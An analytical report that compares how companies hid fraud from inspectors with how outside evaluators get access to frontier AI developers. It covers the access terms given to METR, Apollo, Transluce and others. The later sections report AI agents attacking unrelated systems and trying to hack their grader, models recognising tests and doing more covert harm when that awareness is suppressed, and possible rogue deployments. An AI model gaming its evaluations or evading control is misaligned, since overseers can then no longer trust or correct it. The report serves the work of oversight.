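Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, but it ran most of its tests on ordinary machines bought from other companies. It kept its own analysers, called Edisons, in a separate laboratory code-named Normandy.

American medical laboratories need a certificate from a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and state officials often inspect them on its behalf. The blood-testing company Theranos kept its own testing devices, called Edisons, in a laboratory known as Normandy. Citing the Wall Street Journal, The Verge (2015) reported that managers told staff in Normandy not to go in or out during one inspection. The inspectors toured the laboratory with the ordinary machines and never saw an Edison. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, described similar instructions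 at the trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes. He also said that paper covered the bulletin boards during a New York inspection to keep inspectors from reading them, according to MassDevice's *Celgene scientist testifies to failed partnerships with Theranos due to poor test*.

Inspectors found faults when they visited Theranos in December 2013, and the company said it quickly fixed them, according to Fortune (2016). An inspector who finds some real problems and sees the company correct them may reasonably think the inspection worked.

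Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, helped to expose Theranos. Shultz wrote to New York regulators under an alias and became a source for the Wall Street Journal, according to Dark Daily, a laboratory news site. Cheung complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). In its letter proposing sanctions, CMS called the inspection that followed a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly routine and partly a response to a complaint. The inspectors finished on site in November 2015 and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, then cancelled two years of results from the company's Edison machines because he concluded that they had never worked, according to The Almanac's *Former Theranos lab director voided tests run on company's malperforming Edison devices* (2021).

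Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no finding on the claim that the company hid a laboratory (KQED's *Government says Theranos lab problems pose immediate jeopardy to patients*). That doesn't clear the company, because the inspectors' main job was to decide whether the tests were safe. The evidence of concealment comes mostly from former employees, whose accounts agree. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, but the jury didn't have to decide what she had hidden from inspectors.

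Inspectors at the earlier visit could have picked a few patients' results at random and asked to see the machine that produced each one. Theranos might have lied about which machine it had used, but it would have had to forge the records to match.

### Wirecard: money in somebody else's account

Wirecard claimed that three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed card payments for it and generated most of its profits. It said much of the money went into accounts held by a trustee, so its own bank statements couldn't show whether the money existed.

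After the Financial Times questioned this business in 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of its regular auditor EY, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how little the firm could check for 2016 to 2018. KPMG traced €85 million from the partners into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion more, it had the trustee's word but no bank statements. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered the company's questions.

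Almost all the documents KPMG did get were electronic copies, which it couldn't authenticate, and some arrived months late. Wirecard had said there were no formal minutes of its 2016 and 2017 meetings with the partners, but EY gave KPMG minutes of those meetings four days before the date of KPMG's report.

KPMG concluded that it couldn't say whether the revenue existed, and called this an "obstacle to the investigation", which an auditor would call a scope limitation. Shortly before the report came out, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. The American rules on disclaimers are meant to prevent this kind of selective claim.

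Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and KPMG's first analysis found no significant reason to doubt them. In September 2026, the judge in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former managers said that there was no sign that the partner business had existed (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*). If that is right, the records were presumably fake too, and the forgery was consistent enough to pass KPMG's first analysis.

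KPMG still wanted the responsible offices at the banks to confirm the balances directly, which the pandemic had delayed. In June, two Philippine banks said documents in their names were false. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY couldn't get enough evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts and that some confirmations appeared "spurious", according to BTW Media. Four days later, Wirecard said the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency that week.

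The courts haven't settled who forged which documents. A Munich civil court declared two years of Wirecard's accounts void without deciding whether the bank confirmations were forged. The former head of accounting admitted forging documents about a €50 million payment that KPMG had asked about, but denied taking part in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says that the business was real and that others stole the profits. The court trying him plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

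EY could have looked beyond the trustee's paperwork much earlier. A special investigator found that EY hadn't fully checked the payment systems of two of Wirecard's supposed partners during its 2018 audit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. EY said it couldn't comment because it hadn't received the investigator's report.

### Ranbaxy: test results with false dates

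Before selling a generic drug, a company has to show that the drug will last until its expiry date. It stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. When Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013, it admitted that it had done some of these tests weeks or months later than it told the FDA. It had done others on the same day or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. It had also kept samples in a refrigerator, where a drug usually decays more slowly.

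In 2004 the head of research at the drug company Ranbaxy asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the company's data. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators in different countries with the records it held, and found that much of the supporting data was missing or invented. An FDA reviewer who saw only the final figures couldn't have known this. According to Katherine Eban, directors saw the findings and the company then tried to destroy the evidence.

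After resigning from Ranbaxy, Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name in August 2005. The agency inspected a factory the following February, searched the company's New Jersey offices in 2007, and blocked more than 30 of its drugs in 2008. Even with an insider's help, the FDA took three years to block the drugs. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million as a reward. Eight months after the plea, in January 2014, inspectors surprised workers who were backdating records at another Ranbaxy factory.

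### Matching the method with the access

The four cases, along with some described earlier, involve five methods:

| Method | Example | Access that helps most | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding: not mentioning the problem | JPMorgan and the London Whale's trades; Boeing and the stronger MCAS on the 737 MAX | Private talks with staff | Staff fear for their jobs or don't know enough |
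| Steering: showing inspectors only the good part | Theranos | Free choice of what to see | Inspectors don't know that the other part exists |
| Staging: changing things for the visit | PIP and its hidden silicone | Original records of ordinary days, such as purchase ledgers | The company forges those too |
| Forging: inventing the evidence | Wirecard, Ranbaxy | Evidence directly from a third party | The third party is in on it, or nobody outside has the data |
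| Recognising the test | Volkswagen | Tests in ordinary use | Ordinary conditions vary, which hides small differences |

These matches between kinds of deception and kinds of access are rough. No third party held Ranbaxy's stability data, so inspectors needed the original laboratory records and somebody to tell them where to look. Companies also combine methods, as Volkswagen did when it used software to fool the test and hid the software's existence. An inspector with only one kind of access may push a company towards another kind of deception.

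If inspectors could have only one of these kinds of access, private talks with staff would be a good choice, because employees can tell them which other kinds they need. Employees helped expose all four companies, including Wirecard, where insiders gave documents to the Financial Times. But an employee's story is rarely enough on its own. In Volkswagen's case, measurements on the road gave CARB evidence that the company couldn't dismiss as an employee's grudge.

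### Who detects corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked for whoever first brought each of 216 alleged frauds to light. The cases involved large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 152 of them, somebody other than the company's own management or board exposed the problem:

| Who exposed it | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
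| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for drugs or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Financial analysts found most of the rest. When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the press's share rose to 24% and the auditors' share fell to 7%.

Auditors and the SEC are supposed to find this kind of fraud, but together they found only about a sixth of the cases. Auditors have good access, so their low share probably has more to do with incentives than with access. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company and didn't expose it. Rules may help, since the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards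 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

Employees learn about fraud in the course of their work, but reporting it can damage their careers. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Money seems to persuade some employees to come forward. People who report fraud against the US government can get 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Congress strengthened in 2002, had no detectable effect.

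The shares are approximate, because a journalist who seems to have found a fraud may have had a secret tip from an employee. Dyck and colleagues therefore think they may have undercounted the frauds that employees revealed.

### How much stays hidden?

Researchers can study only the frauds that somebody exposed. "The only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught," Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023). If auditors usually stop fraud before the public hears of it, the table understates how much they catch. The table also omits frauds that nobody found, and the list of concealment methods includes only those that eventually failed.

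Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, partly avoided this problem by studying companies whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after auditing Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. They suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched them for fraud. The economists counted frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny couldn't have deterred them.

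Suppose that frauds come to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny found every fraud, then normal scrutiny finds

1% ÷ 3% ≈ 33%.

If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the share caught in normal times is even lower. With the real data, their best estimate of this share was also 33%, with a confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This implies that at least two-thirds of frauds go undetected in normal times. They estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

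The calculation rests on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies support this, but if it is wrong, the estimate exaggerates how much fraud stays hidden. The estimated share of fraud that is detected also varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors helped reveal to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action. Almost all the cases ended in settlements, so some of the accusations may have been mistaken or weak, and companies under suspicion may attract more accusations of that kind.

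These figures measure how often companies mislead investors, and hidden safety defects could be more or less common. To estimate how common those defects are in the same way, researchers would need a group of factories that were inspected much more closely than similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how safe they were.

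## What access do frontier AI evaluators have now, and what would the precedents change?

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw an AI model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and a model with bad goals could do damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how closely the company monitors its models, which testers can't find out by asking a model questions.

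An incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, strengthened this argument in the summer of 2026. A large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Apollo Research points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test models.

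### The September promises

In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators similar access to his company.

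Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

1. **Independence.** No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator or does other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what it finds. The evaluator has full editorial control.
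2. **Variety.** Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Developers can ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion doesn't have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
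5. **Access.** Evaluators get what the developer's own senior risk assessors get, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The signatories included a METR staff member and the head of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Both signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations would benefit from the access they asked for.

OpenAI soon published its own principles for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Computer security researchers usually do the same for software companies, because criminals can exploit a published flaw until it is fixed. This argument is weaker when the finding is that a company broke a promise.

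At the end of September, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A developer could keep that pledge with a much narrower arrangement than Altman had promised.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work under the new arrangement. The most detailed account of the terms is a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

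METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

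On paper, this is most of what Amodei promised. But access won't be enough on its own. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners:

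| Partner | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
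| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

The partners can see a lot that outsiders normally can't. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that access covers model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that each partner gets what its assessment needs. Transluce can read models' reasoning traces and will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

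But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access they request. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

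NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four partners seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

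Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the pilots are valuable but fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the promise, which he takes as a sign that the company is backing away from it. That may be too pessimistic, since the programme began only three weeks ago. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

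### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit these evaluators. In the EU, the European Commission can also require developers to give it access to their models. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if a model may pose serious risks across the EU, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". Under Article 101, a developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion,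 the limit is €300 million, three times the maximum fine for obstructing an EU competition inspection.

These powers belong to the Commission, so METR or Apollo Research would gain access through them only if the Commission appointed it. The articles cover documents, information and the model, but don't mention private interviews with staff or desks in the developer's offices. Article 92 leaves the detailed procedure, including how to select experts, to an implementing regulation. That regulation matters for independence because the Commission could choose experts whom the developer would not have invited.

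California law puts less pressure on developers to admit outside evaluators. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give evaluators access. The 2025 text of SB 813, a separate bill, would let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and give certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The 2025 text of another bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct.

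SB 813's approach could attract developers who would resist an inspection. But if a certificate protects a company in court, the company has a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, as the maker of PIP breast implants might have done.

### The terms compared

| Term | What evaluators have now | A precedent that differs | What adopting it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Contracts and promises, plus the Commission's own powers in the EU | British auditors' right to a company's books | A law that says who can demand access and to what |
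| Scope | Anthropic: tools like its own risk assessors'. OpenAI: an agreed list | Nuclear residents' access, which matches regular employees' | Agreed exceptions, for example for customer data |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages them. OpenAI restricts some contacts | Bank examiners' power to question people under oath | Private interviews and protection for those who talk |
| Notice and timing | Anthropic: ongoing. OpenAI: fixed periods for at least two pilots | Nuclear residents' unannounced rounds | Permanent teams and records that the developer can't alter |
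| Secrecy | Confidentiality terms agreed with the developer | Prison for officials who leak trade secrets | Similar duties for evaluators and legal protection for what developers share |
| Publication | Anthropic: narrow redactions. OpenAI: wider ones, and limits on internal models | Published audit opinions, which must explain missing evidence | A short list of permitted redactions and a neutral person to settle disputes |
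| Selection and payment | The developer chooses. Payment varies | Gujarat's random assignment and central pool | A body to assign evaluators and a levy to pay them |
| Refusal | The evaluator may be able to say publicly what it didn't get | The SEC's refusal to accept an incomplete audit | Somebody with power over the developer who rejects incomplete evaluations |

### Legal rights and the cost of refusal

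Fortune's headline on Amodei's pledge, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), uses the word "permanent", but Amodei's own word was "ongoing". His pledge gives METR no legal right to stay if Anthropic changes its mind. By contrast, a British company can't suspend its auditor's right to see the books while the auditor is in office.

There is a good case for keeping the terms voluntary for now. Nobody has much experience of embedded evaluation, so a law written today might specify the wrong details. A developer may also offer more access than legislators would think to require. METR's researchers work in Anthropic's offices and talk to its staff, which seems to go well beyond the access described in Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act.

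But a developer can also weaken a voluntary promise with little consequence. Two months after Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI offered something narrower, and the main penalty has been criticism. The developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and their competitors may not want to bear the burden of scrutiny alone. Amodei himself now wants a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

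Such a law needn't settle every detail. The British provision on auditors is only a few paragraphs long and leaves professional standards to others. Legislators could guarantee access to models, records and staff, and let a standards body decide what that access means for a new kind of model.

The consequences of refusing an inspector are harder to copy from other industries. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's similar freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. These rights are valuable because they let readers tell whether an evaluator found no problem or couldn't look for one.

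On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrowed access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether the safeguards would catch it. In a financial audit, such a serious limit on what the auditor could examine could leave a listed American company without a valid filing. If Apollo gives no opinion, OpenAI may get some bad publicity, but it can carry on as before.

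A disclaimer from an AI evaluator would have similar force only if someone the developer depends on insisted on a complete evaluation. This could be a government that controls releases, or perhaps an insurer or a large customer. Evaluators would also need a common rule on when to withhold a conclusion. Without one, a developer could tell investors only about the parts of an evaluation that went well, as Wirecard did with KPMG's investigation.

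### Scope and staff interviews

The pilots restrict conversations with employees more than some kinds of technical evidence, which seems backwards. Employees often know where inspectors should look, as they did at Theranos and Ranbaxy. An OpenAI engineer who is worried about a model may not want to raise it with evaluators if the company has to be told first.

OpenAI is reasonably concerned about informal remarks. An engineer might be wrong, or might describe a colleague's project from memory, and the company would then have to answer for a published error. Attestation deals with this by turning a remark into a statement that OpenAI stands behind. Financial auditors similarly ask managers to confirm important claims in writing.

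This is a problem when the company doesn't want to confirm something true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can see the system's logs, it can confirm this without an attestation from OpenAI. If the logs are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said. A better rule would let the evaluator publish the claim as unconfirmed, alongside the company's reply, after giving the company time to respond.

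Access to Slack is a more difficult case. Employees write about their health and their colleagues there, and about products that have nothing to do with safety. The nuclear inspectors' formula of access equal to a regular employee's would still leave out private messages, because colleagues can't read those either. For the rest, developers could borrow random selection from chemical weapons inspections. Suppose that 50 channels deal with training and safety, and three of them contain evidence of a problem. An evaluator who opens ten at random misses all three with a probability of

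(40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 50%.

Seeing 10 of the 50 channels would give the evaluator a 50% chance of finding the problem, which is much better than no chance, and the developer could keep the other 40 private. The evaluator would have to choose the channels, and the developer would have to preserve the messages sent before it learned which ones were chosen.

### Time, and the danger of automatic release

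Transluce's six-week pilot is short for a new kind of assessment, and Transluce describes it as a first step. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but if OpenAI took a week to answer each of three requests, one after another, half the pilot would be over. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic is closer to a resident inspector's. It lets the team follow up on unexpected questions and see what happens in weeks that nobody prepared for.

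If a model's release depends on the result of an evaluation, the developer has good reasons to want a time limit on the evaluation. If it took as long as the FDA's standard review of a new drug, the model might barely count as frontier by the end. Customers would also have to wait for a model that might be harmless.

To protect developers from delay, a rule could let them release a model automatically if the evaluators haven't finished by a set date. But the developer controls most of the evidence, so if it expected a bad result, it would gain by answering the evaluators slowly. A drug company could gain the same way when drugs were approved automatically unless the FDA objected by a deadline. The FDA's reviewer held thalidomide back by declaring the application incomplete, but an evaluator without that power would have to finish without the missing evidence.

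One argument for automatic release is that an agency with no deadline might delay an application for years. Pausing the deadline while the agency waits for the developer would address much of this risk, but it would require a neutral official who can quickly decide which requests are reasonable. Even then, delaying release wouldn't protect anyone from a model the developer was already using internally, so a limit on internal use might matter more.

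### Secrecy and publication

Developers worry about what happens to information after it leaves the small group that knows it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI's pilots use on-site devices and a secure environment, so sensitive material needn't leave the company's systems.

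These concerns are serious, and the precedents mostly address them by punishing officials who leak instead of restricting what inspectors see. Stealing trade secrets is a crime for private evaluators too, but a careless disclosure would mostly be a matter of contract. A statutory duty of secrecy might make developers more willing to open their records, though evaluators could fairly ask for an exception that lets them warn a regulator about a danger.

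Congress has also let banks give their supervisors privileged documents without losing legal privilege. Anthropic can make METR redact confidential legal advice, but it could lose privilege by showing METR that advice in the first place. Congress could help AI developers by extending the banks' protection to documents that developers give evaluators.

The bank precedent is less applicable to publishing. Bank examiners can keep their findings secret and still be effective because they can order a bank to change. METR can't give developers orders, so publication is almost its only way of putting pressure on them. A redaction therefore weakens METR much more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

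For the same reason, the wording of the redaction clause matters a lot. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to several companies' internal models, and the developers approved which non-public information it could include. Anthropic's new redaction categories are much narrower. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows redaction of "other non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact something just because it is unfavourable, which is a useful safeguard.

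OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest restriction to justify in full. Competitors could learn something from a detailed report on an unreleased model. But Apollo's case for embedded evaluation rests partly on the danger of models the public hasn't seen, and the public can't learn much about that danger from a report limited to released models. The board's safety committee will see the full findings, so somebody other than the managers will have a chance to act. OpenAI could also let evaluators publish a conclusion without the technical details, such as whether the internal tests were adequate.

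### Are the evaluators independent?

Frontier developers can refuse any evaluator they dislike, except one the Commission appoints. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four partners. Both may have chosen well, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI did, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism even if the developer doesn't pay it. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest, but it hopes for broader access next year, and OpenAI will decide whether to give it.

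Evaluators can answer that their reputation depends on being candid, and so far they have published some things that don't flatter their hosts. METR found in a November report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, which NPR says raised concerns about how close companies are to letting AI build its own successors. Transluce and Apollo both published the restrictions they had accepted. These publications are better evidence of independence than a promise, but readers can't tell from them what an evaluator decided not to ask for.

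Some partners' independence is more obviously in doubt. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an adviser that reports mainly to the company is not an external inspector in the way an auditor is.

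Accenture, a large consulting firm, is a harder case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to large companies. That looks like the kind of other significant business that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out. In Accenture's favour, it is far too big to depend on one client, and it knows how businesses use AI in practice. But TÜV Rheinland had similar advantages and still missed the fraud at the breast implant maker it certified.

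Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Its proposed rules for the industry, summarised by The Decoder, would make developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Assignment would remove one of the main incentives to please the client, as it did in Gujarat. The evaluator would still need to be paid, and a levy on all developers would keep its pay from depending on any one of them.

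Gujarat also had many licensed auditors and a simple way to repeat their measurements. If only a few organisations can competently evaluate a frontier model, a regulator that assigns them at random may send biologists to investigate a training run. The regulator could instead choose among organisations with the right expertise, and have a second team repeat part of the work without telling the first team which part.

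## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

A well-paid, independent evaluator who could open every file at an AI developer would still face problems that a drug inspector doesn't. Some come from the technology, and others arise because the industry is young and legislation lags behind it.

### No agreed standard

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that the company didn't write and can't change. The engineers in Gujarat had a legal limit for smoke, and the IAEA has a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium. There is no accepted threshold for when a frontier model is safe enough to use, so developers set their own and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise them.

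Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

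An accounting firm with doubts like METR's would have to issue a clean opinion, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and could look up which one applied. METR had no such rules. Its review was also fairly light, because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Even when a threshold exists, informed people may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

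Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for testing them. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to behave more like scientists and publish enough evidence for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. This would also help outsiders tell which evaluators were too friendly to developers.

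Evidence that helps people agree on a standard may also help competitors build stronger models. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

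Evaluators can still check particular claims without a general standard. In its February report, Anthropic used an internal survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around a developer's safety claims, with evaluators trying to confirm or refute each one. Checking claims is much less than certifying that a model is safe, but accountants audited companies for more than a century before the PCAOB existed to set standards.

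### A model may recognise the test

Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests because engineers had written software to do it, so some employees knew and could admit it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The developer's own tests may then mislead the developer too, and inspectors can't uncover the problem by questioning employees who don't know about it.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models. During tests, models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. Ordinary test results therefore probably make such models look safer than they are.

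Those figures are a year old, and the problem has since become harder to detect. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs, but the effects were small on average. Older models' reasoning traces sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' traces no longer do. A low rate of recognition in the traces is therefore only weak evidence that models don't recognise who is asking. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

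Developers can't solve this by making a model think everything is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by testing its cars on the road. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to do something similar by sampling what a model does when nothing signals that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen, which matters a lot if the problem is a rare catastrophe. Apollo Research wants access to models' internals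 partly because researchers might be able to use it to detect or suppress a model's awareness of being tested. But Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

### The danger can come before the product

The FAA approves a new airliner before airlines start flying it, which makes sense because it can't put passengers at risk until then. An AI model can do damage before release, while the developer is still training it or using it internally. Early this year, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running without the company's authorisation, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

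Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. A law that required a certificate only at release wouldn't have applied to Model 2.

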